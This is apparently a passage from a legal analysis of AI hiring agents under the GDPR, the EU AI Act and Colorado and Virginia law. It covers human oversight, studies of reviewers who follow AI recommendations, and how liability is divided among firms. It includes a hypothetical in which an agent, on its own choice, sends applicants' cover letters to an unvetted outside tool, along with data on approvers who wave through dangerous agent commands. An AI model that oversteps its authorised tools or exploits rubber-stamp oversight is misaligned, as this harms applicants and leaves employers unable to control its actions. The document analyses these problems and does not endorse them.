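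### From a credit score to an agent's outputs

"Solely" is easier to meet for the 360 applicants in Munich who never reached the recruiter than it was for OQ. Their applications ended without any human involvement, whereas in OQ's case a bank acted on the score.

The employer's best argument is that it made only one decision, whom to hire, and that a human made it. It would say that everything the agent did beforehand was preparation. SCHUFA helps the applicants mainly because the Court rejected this kind of argument. Even if a provider showed that an intake tool was preparatory under the AI Act, the same step could still be a decision under the GDPR.

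The ruling most closely fits the outside assessment company, which, like SCHUFA, produces an automated score about a person and passes it to another firm. If the agent gave the slots to the 40 highest scores, a low score always led to exclusion, and the company probably made a decision of its own about each of the 50. If the agent also read CVs and sometimes preferred a lower-scoring applicant, the company could argue that the agent did not draw strongly on its score.

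It is less clear whether the ruling extends to outputs that stay inside one firm, such as the agent's note that a date is missing. The Court reasoned from a three-party case in which the lender lacked the information the applicant needed. An employer that runs its own agent can't claim someone else made the shortlist.

An Austrian case suggests that the SCHUFA test does not require three parties and can apply when the same body produces an estimate and uses it. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on a program that the public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had accepted the program because the service's advisers had the final say. The higher court set that judgment aside and applied the SCHUFA test, which depends on how far the estimate determines what the adviser does.

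Even so, treating every tool call as a decision would not be sensible, because the employer would need an exception for thousands of small operations, most of which affect nobody. The law already sets a limit by requiring a significant effect. Noting a missing date has no such effect by itself, but closing the file does.

The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but it addressed what a firm must explain, not how strongly a firm must rely on a score for the rules on automated decisions to apply. No court appears to have applied SCHUFA to an AI agent.

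### When no single score decides

SCHUFA concerned a single influential score, but an agent may collect several scores that each have less influence. Suppose the Munich employer uses three outside companies instead of one. Each marks half of the applicants as unsuitable, independently of the others, and the employer rejects anyone with at least two such marks.

An applicant whom the first company marks as unsuitable fails 75% of the time, since she passes only if both other companies approve her. If the first company approves her, she fails 25% of the time. The first company's mark matters, but an unfavourable one doesn't lead to rejection in almost all cases. With seven companies and a majority rule, an unfavourable mark from any one of them leads to rejection only about 66% of the time. The scores together decide every case, but the more scores an employer buys, the easier it is for each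 supplier to say that nobody draws strongly on its score.

If the agent counts the marks and closes the files, the employer has still made a solely automated decision. The applicant has a claim against the employer, but it can't tell her how any company arrived at its mark, and each company will say it decided nothing. That recreates much of the gap the Court wanted to close.

The applicant's position is worse if a recruiter counts the marks and follows the majority. The employer will then say that a human decided, and the suppliers will say that none of their scores had enough influence on the decision. A court could respond by treating the scores as one combined output. The reasoning in SCHUFA supports this, since a firm should not be able to circumvent Article 22 by buying three scores instead of one, but the judgment refers throughout to a single value.

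The problem mostly disappears when one agent performs every step. The applicant who fell from 85th to 93rd because of eight small flaws would not need to show that any one of them was decisive. The automated decision is the agent's rejection of her for ranking below 90th, and the agent produced that ranking from all eight flaws.

### The exceptions and the stalled reform

Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for entering into a contract, and the Munich employer could argue that its automated selection qualifies. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accept this argument for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and has no other practicable way to draw up a shortlist. The Munich employer's argument is weak, because a recruiter could read its 400 applications in a week or two.

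Explicit consent is the other realistic exception. It has to be freely given, but an applicant who must agree before she can apply has little real choice.

The reform that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would have let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, so the size of the applicant pool would have mattered far less. It would also have reworded the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

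The change in wording alone might have made little difference, because the Court of Justice already allows these decisions only in the listed cases. The weaker necessity test was the more serious change for job applicants.

Member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. The Council began examining a first compromise in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their apparent removal. The Council's presidency presented a revised version on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favoured parts of the reform, predicted that the Council would deliver less than the Commission wanted. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that the GDPR proposal still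 had to go through the legislative process at the start of July. Parliament could take up the changes again, but for now employers must follow the existing article.

### The 360 in Munich and in Denver

The 50 applicants who were assessed but not invited have a good claim in both cities. In Denver it entitles them to an explanation and perhaps a review, while in Munich the employer is barred from making the decision this way unless an exception applies. The 110 have a stronger claim in Munich than in Denver. A consistently applied cut-off may help the employer in Colorado, but under Article 22 a time limit that software alone enforces is still automated processing. The article covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that a decision can count even if it involves no evaluation of the person, although the preamble and parts of SCHUFA suggest that an evaluation is needed.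 The 200 have an uncertain claim in both cities if the agent only worked through a queue. Their claim is somewhat stronger in Munich, because Article 22 refers to a decision that significantly "affects" a person, whereas Colorado's act requires a decision about that person.

When a recruiter takes a real part in the decision, however, Colorado's act can cover more than Article 22 does. If a low score accounts for a fifth of her reason for rejecting someone she interviewed, Colorado's act may apply, depending on how its rules treat the rest of her review, but Article 22 almost certainly does not.

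## Whether a human who approves the agent's work is the decision-maker

The employer's simplest defense in any of the three cities is that the agent decided nothing, because a recruiter chose the five people it hired. The recruiter did choose those five, but whether she also decided about the 360 applicants who never reached her depends on when she entered the process and what she could find out at that point.

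### Five places for a person in the chain

| The recruiter's role | What she does | What she can know about the people dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Answers yes or no to every tool call | The 110 closures, one by one |
| Approving batches | Approves a list, such as 110 files to close or 90 to assess | Who is on the list and, if the screen shows it, who is not |
| Choosing from what is left | Interviews 40 people and hires 5 | At most, that 360 others applied |
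| Watching, with power to stop | Follows a log and can halt the agent | What the agent did, if she reads the log in time |
| Setting the goal | Types "fill these five openings" and reads the result | Nothing, unless she asks |

Requiring a recruiter to approve each action works badly in hiring, although it sounds like the strictest control. The agent sends 150 messages, closes 110 files, submits 90 for assessment and offers 40 interview slots, so the recruiter would have 390 requests to approve. Only the 110 closures remove anyone. The other 250 people lose their chance because the agent requests nothing further for them, so the recruiter has no request to refuse.

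She can learn more by approving batches. If the agent shows her 290 files and proposes to assess 90, she can look at the other 200 and ask why they were left out, which she can't do if the screen lists only the 90. Watching a log has the same gap as approving single actions, and the 48-hour limit may run out while she is asleep. Halting the agent would stop it from closing more files, but wouldn't reopen the ones it had already closed.

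An employee who wrote the 48-hour limit into the agent's instructions made a rule without knowing anything about the 110, which is different from deciding about each of them. If writing the rule counted as human involvement in each case, hardly any decision would be fully automated, since somebody always sets up the software.

### Legal tests of real involvement

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the Munich employer needs to show that a person was meaningfully involved. The EU's data protection authorities warn in guidelines that a firm can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", a passage the Dutch regulator quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, lists the guidelines' conditions in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the person needs the authority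 and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The firm should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

The recruiter meets these conditions for the 40 people she interviews. She has formal authority over the other 360 decisions, because she could open any file and overrule the agent, but she considered no data about those people. Her interviews also don't turn the agent's earlier rejections into human decisions, since under the SCHUFA ruling an automated step can itself be a decision even if a human acts later.

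Formal authority to override a system is weak evidence that a person makes the decision. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* recounts an example from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Advisors could override a system's classifications but often failed to do so effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organization. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarizes the supervisor's conditions for effective oversight, which include access to all necessary information and freedom to act without fear of repercussions.

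California's rules are more precise. According to the National Law Review, a human counts as involved only if she does three things:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information
- has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If the employer also hired in California, the recruiter would probably meet that state's requirements for the 40, provided she knew what an interview slot meant and didn't think the agent had booked everyone who was qualified. She would fail the requirement to review and analyze for the 360. The employer would struggle to avoid this by calling the whole process one decision, because California's rules also apply to the denial of an opportunity, and each of the 360 lost one without any analysis by her.

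If the human review passes the test in California, the software falls outside the definition of ADMT for that decision. In Colorado, a similar review only helps the employer rebut a presumption of influence.

Article 14 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Providers must match oversight measures to the system's risks and autonomy, so an agent should need more of them than a scoring tool does.

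Even once the EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply to hiring systems, the Act will not require anyone to confirm a rejection. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identifications. An employer could therefore satisfy Article 14 by giving a trained employee a log and a stop button, and still reject 110 people through decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR.

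The power to reverse an output also does little to help the 200 applicants who were left waiting, because the agent may have produced no output about them. A provider could fix this by giving the overseer a list of the files the agent left untouched. Article 14 doesn't mention such a list, but the duty to let overseers monitor the system and detect anomalies arguably requires one.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effect of naming automation bias in the statute. On this bias, Article 14 only requires providers to enable people to be aware of it, and contains no measure of whether they resist it.

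### Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

In one survey, 80% of organizations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Kyra Wilson, a doctoral student, cites the figure in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), which describes her team's experiment on how much human review changes the outcome.

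In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth clearly lacked the qualifications. Participants first chose without help. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations, which the researchers had set to favor neither group or to favor one group moderately or completely.

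For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations picked more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the software recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant followed them.

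The experiment doesn't show that people will follow software to a worse candidate, because the four main candidates were equally good and a sensible person might use the recommendation to break a tie. Few participants were professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on the result. However, all five candidates stayed on the screen, so participants could choose someone the software had passed over more easily than the Denver recruiter could, and they still mostly chose the people it recommended.

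*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports very different behavior by admissions officers in a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied it. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but showing the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

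Every application carried a score, so the experiment doesn't show what officers would have done without one. It shows only that the particular score they saw made little difference. The officers were professionals who read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score to advance, drop or route anyone. Their review was therefore close to the standard in the EU guidance, and it seems to have been genuine. The result doesn't support an employer whose software removes applicants before the expert starts reading.

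Data from working recruiters fall between these two results. Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, can look for people to contact about a vacancy in a list of 100 candidates suggested by software, or skip the list and search more than 180,000 CVs themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the gender balance of the results across 58,765 jobs, using a ratio in which 1 means that women and men were selected at equal rates.

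| Who selected the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, top suggestions | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| – contacts from their own later searches | 0.88 |

The recruiters improved on the software's gender balance even when they chose from its list, without seeing candidates' names, photos or gender. But the best balance came from their own searches beyond the list, and the recruiter in the hiring example never searches beyond it. In Kaya and Bogers's study, recruiters decided for each job whether to check the list, partly based on how hard the job looked. Because jobs were not assigned at random, differences between them may explain some of the difference in balance. The figures also cover whom the recruiters contacted, not who was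 hired, and gender balance is only one measure of a good selection.

### How often users of agents step in

Good data on how people supervise agents come mostly from programming, where agents spread first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them, and that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

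Anthropic also looked at individual tool calls by agents that other firms had built on its models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper estimates because the model that classified the calls sometimes misclassified calls with no human involvement as having some. Anthropic also couldn't see any review that happened later in a customer's own process.

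*SWE-chat* (2026), which has independent data on coding agents, found that users interrupted less often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. A programmer can push back because she can see the agent's mistake, often when the program doesn't run, but a recruiter gets no such signal when the agent closes the file of an applicant who would have excelled at the job.

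Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This figure alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A recruiter with 390 requests to approve would reach the 50th about an eighth of the way through.

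The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. Still, the form of the request seems to matter. Anthropic also reports that when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may simply disagree with plans more often than with single commands, but a plan also gives them something they can judge. An employer that wants real review should probably ask its recruiter to approve the proposed selection of 90 people from 290, with reasons, instead of 390 separate steps.

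People who check an agent's finished work carefully may still pay little attention to its actions along the way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

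The respondents were not a representative sample, and they reported their own habits. But the pattern would fit a recruiter who prepares thoroughly for 40 interviews and clicks "approve" on 110 closures. Her interview notes would not be evidence that she had looked at any of the closed files.

### Whether human review should take a decision outside the rules

Privacy and consumer groups led by EPIC want regulators to disregard a human who rubber-stamps the result. If a signature exempts a decision from the law, the cheapest way to comply is to pay somebody to sign. This is a serious worry because the University of Washington experiment and Anthropic's test suggest that a reviewer can approve nearly everything in good faith, perhaps believing that she is making the decisions.

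Business groups argue that rules should not cover decisions in which people take part. CalChamber (2025), California's main business lobby, told the state's privacy agency (CPPA) that the opt-out duties in its rules had to be limited to decisions made without human involvement. The agency instead adopted its test of substantial replacement. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarizes comments and responses, reports that at least one commenter still called the test too broad and that the agency disagreed.

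Crenshaw's point about incentives in Colorado also applies here, since a reviewer who changes none of a firm's duties adds cost without any legal benefit. That cost may be high. According to a second National Law Review article, California's exception is likely to put the work on relatively senior people, who have the authority to change decisions. But firms have other reasons to employ reviewers, because employers remain liable for discrimination and presumably want to hire the best applicants.

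Most of the conflict disappears if the law counts human review separately for each applicant. The employer would then have the extra duties for the 360 applicants whose files nobody opened, but not for the 40 the recruiter interviewed. It would also have a reason to pay for more review, because each file a person properly considered would reduce its duties. Participants in the Washington experiment had about a minute for each qualified candidate. At that speed, the recruiter could read the other 360 applications in about six hours.

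It is harder to say whether a one-minute look should count, because participants who had that minute mostly followed the software. The admissions officers had much more material to consider. A regulator could ask what the reviewer read besides the agent's output and how often she changed the result. A low rate of changes is ambiguous, because the agent may be right. A better check would copy Anthropic's method. The employer could place a few strong test applications among the files that the agent proposes to close and count how many the recruiter keeps open.

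### When nobody decides

A firm can be held to its duties even if the recruiter didn't decide about the 360 and the agent is not a legal person. Article 22 exists for decisions that no human made, Colorado's act and Virginia's vetoed bill also cover them, and all three place their duties on firms.

For decades, US contract law has let firms benefit from the deals their programs make and required them to honor those deals. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which both Colorado and Virginia have adopted, two firms' programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. It would be strange if the same firm could deny responsibility for its program's rejections.

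This approach attributes a decision to the firm only if a decision was made, so it may not help the 200 people in Denver if the agent only worked through a queue.

The recruiter didn't look at the files of the other 160, so the employer doesn't have the evidence it would need to say that she decided on them. Its only alternative is to say that no human decided, which describes an automated decision.

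## Which firm is responsible when several firms' tools act

If no human decided about the 360 applicants, a firm has to take responsibility for what the agent did to them, and four firms were involved. The employer wanted to hire five people and started the agent. A software company sold the employer the agent, a second company developed the agent's language model, and a third owns the assessment tool that scored 90 of the applicants. The laws assign duties by role, and one firm can have two roles or none.

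| Firm | Colorado, SB 26-189 | Virginia, HB 2094 (vetoed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer | Deployer, if the bill covered job applicants | Deployer |
| Seller of the hiring agent | Developer | Developer | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Developer of the language model | Developer only if it supplied the model for such uses and knew of this one | Probably none | Provider of a general-purpose model |
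| Owner of the assessment tool | Developer, possibly also deployer | Developer | Provider of a high-risk system, possibly also deployer |

### Developers and deployers in Colorado

In Colorado, developers owe duties to deployers, and deployers owe duties to consumers, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). A rejected applicant therefore has rights only against a deployer, which the act defines as a person "doing business in Colorado" that deploys covered automated decision-making technology. The employment law firm Constangy concludes in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* that an employer using a vendor's technology will generally be the deployer, and that an employer based in another state can be one too.

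The seller of the hiring agent is a developer because it sells covered ADMT. An employer that builds its own agent is usually only a deployer. Colorado's definition of "developer" excludes anyone who develops a system for internal purposes, including use by affiliates, and doesn't make it available to others for consequential decisions. The same exclusion covers the company whose recruiter turned a general assistant into a screening tool.

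It is less clear whether the company behind the language model is a developer. A firm that makes a component is a developer if the component was designed, marketed, documented or contracted to be part of covered ADMT. A model sold for general office work may not meet that test, although advertising that shows recruiters using it would make it more likely to. Even if the model meets the test, the company is not a developer if another firm integrated the model into covered ADMT without the company's "actual knowledge".

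Actual knowledge is a demanding standard, since it isn't enough that the company should have known. A model developer with 100,000 business customers probably doesn't know what most of them build. It does know if the seller signed a contract describing a recruiting product, or if its own sales staff helped set up the product. The exemption is fair to a company that couldn't have documented a use it didn't know about, but it also gives that company a reason not to ask customers what they are building. Another exemption applies when an unaffiliated firm modifies a system in a way that changes its intended use. If the seller retrained a general model to rank applicants, the seller would be the developer and the original company could be exempt.

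The Colorado Department of Law tried to close part of this gap in August by proposing rules for a "midstream developer", a firm that builds covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to others. This developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation for each component and pass it to its customers. The draft's example, which matches the seller of the hiring agent almost exactly, is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

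The rule depends on somebody having written the documentation. If the model developer had no actual knowledge, it did not have to write any, and the seller has nothing to pass on. The example allows for this by asking for documentation only "to the extent possible". The August text also mistakenly cited section 6-1-1704, which covers deployers' notices to consumers, instead of section 6-1-1702, which covers the documents that developers must write.

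### Vendors that run the system themselves

The assessment company doesn't hand its software to the employer. It receives 90 files, runs its own tool and returns 90 scores. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law conceded that the act "does not explicitly contemplate" a deployer that doesn't operate the technology. It asked whether the rules should:

- define an "ADMT vendor" and state that a deployer can run ADMT through one
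- make the deployer responsible for all deployer duties regardless of who runs the system
- require vendors to help answer applicants' requests for data and correction, as processors must under the state's privacy act
- free vendors from duties when their customer is exempt

Ogletree Deakins (2026) listed this division of duties among the main subjects on which the attorney general wanted comments.

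The August draft's definition of "deploy" made the problem worse. It depended on use, so it arguably covered the assessment company whenever the company scored an applicant. Because the act doesn't limit a decision to one deployer, each of the 50 people who were assessed but not invited should, on that reading, get two explanations, including one from a company they never applied to. The better reading is probably that the employer uses the scores and the assessment company supplies them, but the text is unclear.

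The department raised the hard case of a staffing agency that operates the ADMT while an employer relies on its output. It asked which of them should carry the deployer's duties, and whether the answer changes if the applicant deals only with the agency. A staffing agency often decides which applicants the employer hears about, as the hiring agent does in Denver. If only the employer is the deployer, it has to explain rejections of people whose names it never received, but if only the agency is, the employer can avoid those duties by outsourcing the initial screening.

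The October draft answered part of this by holding deployers responsible for knowing what their vendors do. As Crenshaw describes it, the draft presumed that a deployer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on its behalf, including a data broker's own sources. If third parties held an applicant's data, the deployer would have had fifteen days to give the applicant a list of all of them. Crenshaw asked the department to drop the presumption and require a deployer to name only its direct supplier.

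His objection has some support in the statute, which requires a deployer to give details such as the sources of data only "to the extent" that it receives the information from the developer. A presumption that the deployer knows more is hard to reconcile with that limit. But the applicant has no contract with any of these vendors and can't make them give her information, whereas the employer can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't disclose its sources. In his account of the adopted rules, Staney assumes that the deployer is the employer.

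Lenders, too, often pay separate companies to service loans and collect debts. The adopted rules expressly include both activities in financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If a servicer's AI agent refuses to lower a borrower's monthly payments, the servicer used the technology, but the lender owns the loan and may have written the policy that the agent applied. Each can plausibly claim that the other is the deployer, and the borrower knows only the servicer.

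### Roles in Virginia

Virginia's vetoed bill divided duties between developers and deployers in much the same way. A deployer was a business that used a high-risk system to make a consequential decision in the state. The bill probably would not have covered the model developer, because it applied only to systems "specifically intended" for such decisions and a general model has no specific purpose. The sellers of the hiring agent and the assessment tool would both have been developers.

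The VCDPA instead uses roles from privacy law. A controller may use a processor, which handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The large Richmond landlord with 400 rental applications is the controller, and the company that hosts its AI agent is a processor. These roles depend on the facts and can change. If the hosting company began using the applications to build its own tenant database, it would become a controller for that use.

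In principle, this scheme handles chains of firms fairly well. A processor must follow the controller's instructions, help it respond to consumers and bind each subcontractor to the same duties in a written contract. The tenant's right to opt out still applies against the landlord, however many companies handle her file. But the act exempts consumer reporting agencies and users of their reports to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the activity. Many tenant-screening companies are consumer reporting agencies. If the agent buys a report from one of them, the landlord can argue that this step falls outside the state act, which leaves the tenant with her federal rights to see and dispute the report.

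### Providers, deployers and Article 25

In the EU, the seller of the hiring agent is the provider of a high-risk system. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, including a duty to give documentation to firms that build on it. That duty has applied since 2 August 2025, whether or not the developer knows that a customer works in recruiting. The Munich employer's supplier is therefore entitled to documentation that the Denver employer's supplier may not get.

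The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. A staffing agency that runs its own software and decides how to use it is fairly clearly the deployer, even though its client does the hiring. The definition's weakness is that a client that only receives a shortlist can say it never used the system. The Munich employer controls, through its agent, when the assessment tool runs, but has no say in how the tool works. Either company could be the deployer, and possibly both are.

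Article 25 can move the provider's duties from one firm to another. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

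An employer falls under the third case if it sets up a general assistant to screen applicants when the assistant's maker has ruled out its use in hiring. The employer must then manage risks, write technical documentation and register the system, in addition to its duties as a deployer. In Colorado, the same employer remains only a deployer.

It is unclear whether a recruiter changes a system's purpose by typing a single prompt such as "sort these applicants". A literal reading of the article suggests that she does, because it applies to deployers and names general-purpose systems. If she doesn't, nobody has a provider's duties for a use that is plainly high-risk. However, the Act expects a provider to complete its assessment before the system goes into service, and nobody can do that in the time it takes to enter a prompt. A court might find a change of purpose only in lasting arrangements,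 such as saved screening instructions that the whole personnel department uses, and treat a single prompt as a deployer's failure to follow the instructions for use.

The first provider normally has to cooperate with the new one and give it the information and technical access it needs. But the first provider has no duty to hand over documentation if it clearly barred customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a ban would therefore have to document a system it didn't build, without the builder's help. That is harsh, but it gives the employer a strong reason to buy a product made for hiring.

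Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller, and the company that hosts the agent is normally its processor. The assessment company will also want to be a processor, since processors have fewer duties, but the SCHUFA ruling makes that difficult. If a score determines who gets an interview so strongly that it is itself a decision, the company that produces it by its own method looks like a controller for that decision.

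### A tool that no contract foresaw

In the arrangements described so far, each firm knew that it was part of a chain, but an agent can use several firms' tools without every firm knowing. The program around the model can take tool descriptions from a fixed list or a public directory. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, gives tool owners a common format for these descriptions, so an agent can call a tool that the agent's seller never tested.

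Suppose the assessment company's service fails one evening. The Denver agent searches a directory and finds a tool that rates the tone of restaurant reviews. It submits the 90 applicants' cover letters and offers slots to the 40 applicants whose letters score as most positive. The tool's owner sees 90 short texts and charges a few cents for each.

Under the August draft's definition, the employer is still the deployer even if no manager knew of the tool. The tool's owner is almost certainly not a developer, because it never intended its product for hiring and doesn't know that an agent has made it part of a hiring system. The owner may not do business in Colorado either. Only the employer has a duty to explain what the scores mean, and it may not know that the tool exists.

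The result is less clear if the agent picks a rival résumé-scoring tool. The owner of that tool is a developer in its own right, because the tool is made for hiring. The owner could still invoke the exemption for components by arguing that the agent integrated the tool without the owner's knowledge. A court should probably limit the exemption to firms that are developers only because they make a component. Otherwise, a company that sells hiring scores could avoid its duties whenever an agent rather than a person ordered the scores.

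The act also does not identify anyone who combined the tools. A firm that modifies a system becomes a developer only if it makes a "deliberate change" to the system. The model generated the choice of tool, and no employee of the seller or the employer intended it. The seller did deliberately build an agent that picks its own tools, which is a better basis for holding the seller responsible than the agent's choice of a particular tool.

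The August draft would have made such a choice risky for the employer. Fisher Phillips warned that if a vendor can't supply the principal reasons for an individual output, an employer won't be able to use its tool for Colorado employment decisions. The law firm Seyfarth added that a deployer may have to name both an intermediary and the original source of the data, and that a vendor's standard assurance of lawful collection doesn't identify them. A purchasing department can check for these things before it signs a contract, but an agent that selects a tool in two seconds from a one-paragraph description won't, unless someone has instructed it to or has limited it to tools that passed.

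EU law comes closer to forbidding the choice. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any firm that supplies tools or services used in that system. The agreement must set out the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The hiring agent's seller has no agreement with the review-rating company, so it would be in breach once the high-risk duties begin, unless it can show that the employer opened the agent to outside tools against the seller's instructions.

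The GDPR already has the same effect. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in another processor, and must bind that processor by contract. When the agent sends 90 Munich cover letters to an unknown company, the hosting company has probably broken that rule, and the employer has probably disclosed personal data without a legal basis. Employers in Munich therefore have good reason to limit their agents to a fixed list of tools now rather than wait until December 2027.

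### An agent that works for the applicant

Applicants can use AI agents too. Suppose one of the 150 people the Denver agent contacts has her own agent, which reads her email and answers routine questions. Her agent classifies the employer's message as spam, and after 48 hours the hiring agent closes her file.

The applicant isn't a deployer in Colorado, because applying for a job is not doing business there in any ordinary sense. The company that sold her the agent is probably not a developer, since it made the tool to help her apply, not to influence how employers select applicants. The employer's agent still closed her file, so the employer owes her whatever duties it owes the other 109 applicants, although it can more fairly say that she was responsible for the failure to reply.

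The result is different if the hiring agent offers her one of the 40 interview slots and her own agent declines because her calendar is full. The employer denied her nothing, so there is no adverse outcome to explain. Her agent made an important decision about her job prospects, but none of the duties in Colorado's act apply to it. She can rely only on her contract with the agent's seller and general consumer law.

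The AI Act leads to a similar result through its exception for personal, non-professional activity. A job search should fall under that exception even though it concerns work, because the job seeker isn't yet carrying on the profession she hopes to enter, and it would be strange to give her a deployer's duties toward herself. The seller of her agent is a provider, but probably not of a high-risk system, because the high-risk list covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, whereas her agent selects jobs.

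When the applicant and the employer both use agents, the employer's records will show a reply from the applicant that she has never seen. If her agent invents an end date for her last job and the hiring agent rejects her because of it, both firms' software worked from her data, and neither firm made the error she would want to correct.

### Dividing liability

Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's act covers liability for discrimination, which is separate from the act's disclosure duties. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" under state anti-discrimination law for a consequential decision that covered automated decision-making technology materially influenced. The court must then allocate relative fault among deployers and developers. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for.

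If one of the 50 won a hypothetical award of $100,000, a court might find the employer 50% at fault, the agent's seller 30% and the assessment company 20%. The Colorado General Assembly declined to create joint and several liability, so she could collect the whole sum from any one of them only where existing law already permits it. Otherwise, she may lose $20,000 if the assessment company is bankrupt. The model developer bears no share of the fault if it lacked actual knowledge, because the section allocates fault only among deployers and developers.

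The GDPR protects a claimant better on this point. Where several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares. An applicant in Munich could collect full compensation from the employer, which could then seek the assessment company's share.

Relative fault is hard to measure when several firms' tools act in sequence. If three cuts each pass women at 92% of the rate for men, the combined rate falls below the four-fifths line. Assume the employer set the 48-hour limit, the seller's agent chose the 90 files and the assessment company's scores decided the slots. Each firm can truthfully say that its own cut stayed well above 80%, yet without any one of the cuts, the combined figure would have stayed above the line. The arithmetic suggests equal shares of fault, but a court might assign more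 to the firm that could see all three results, which is the employer or the seller, not the assessment company.

The act doesn't let the defendants use this allocation to put part of the blame on the applicant, unless existing law already allows it. An employer sued by one of the 110 can't use the section to argue that her award should be smaller because she answered late.

A contract can't freely shift these shares either. Software sellers often require customers to indemnify them, which means covering their losses if somebody sues. Colorado voids such a term to the extent that it would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Neither the agent's seller, with its 30% share, nor the employer, with its 50%, can use such a term to make the other pay its share. Both may buy insurance. The ban doesn't protect an employer that used a product in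 a way the developer never intended or contracted for, if the developer met its documentation duties.

Because the ban covers the acts of developers and deployers, a model company that is neither can probably still require the agent's seller to indemnify it. The companies with the most bargaining power may be the ones that can keep their old contract terms.

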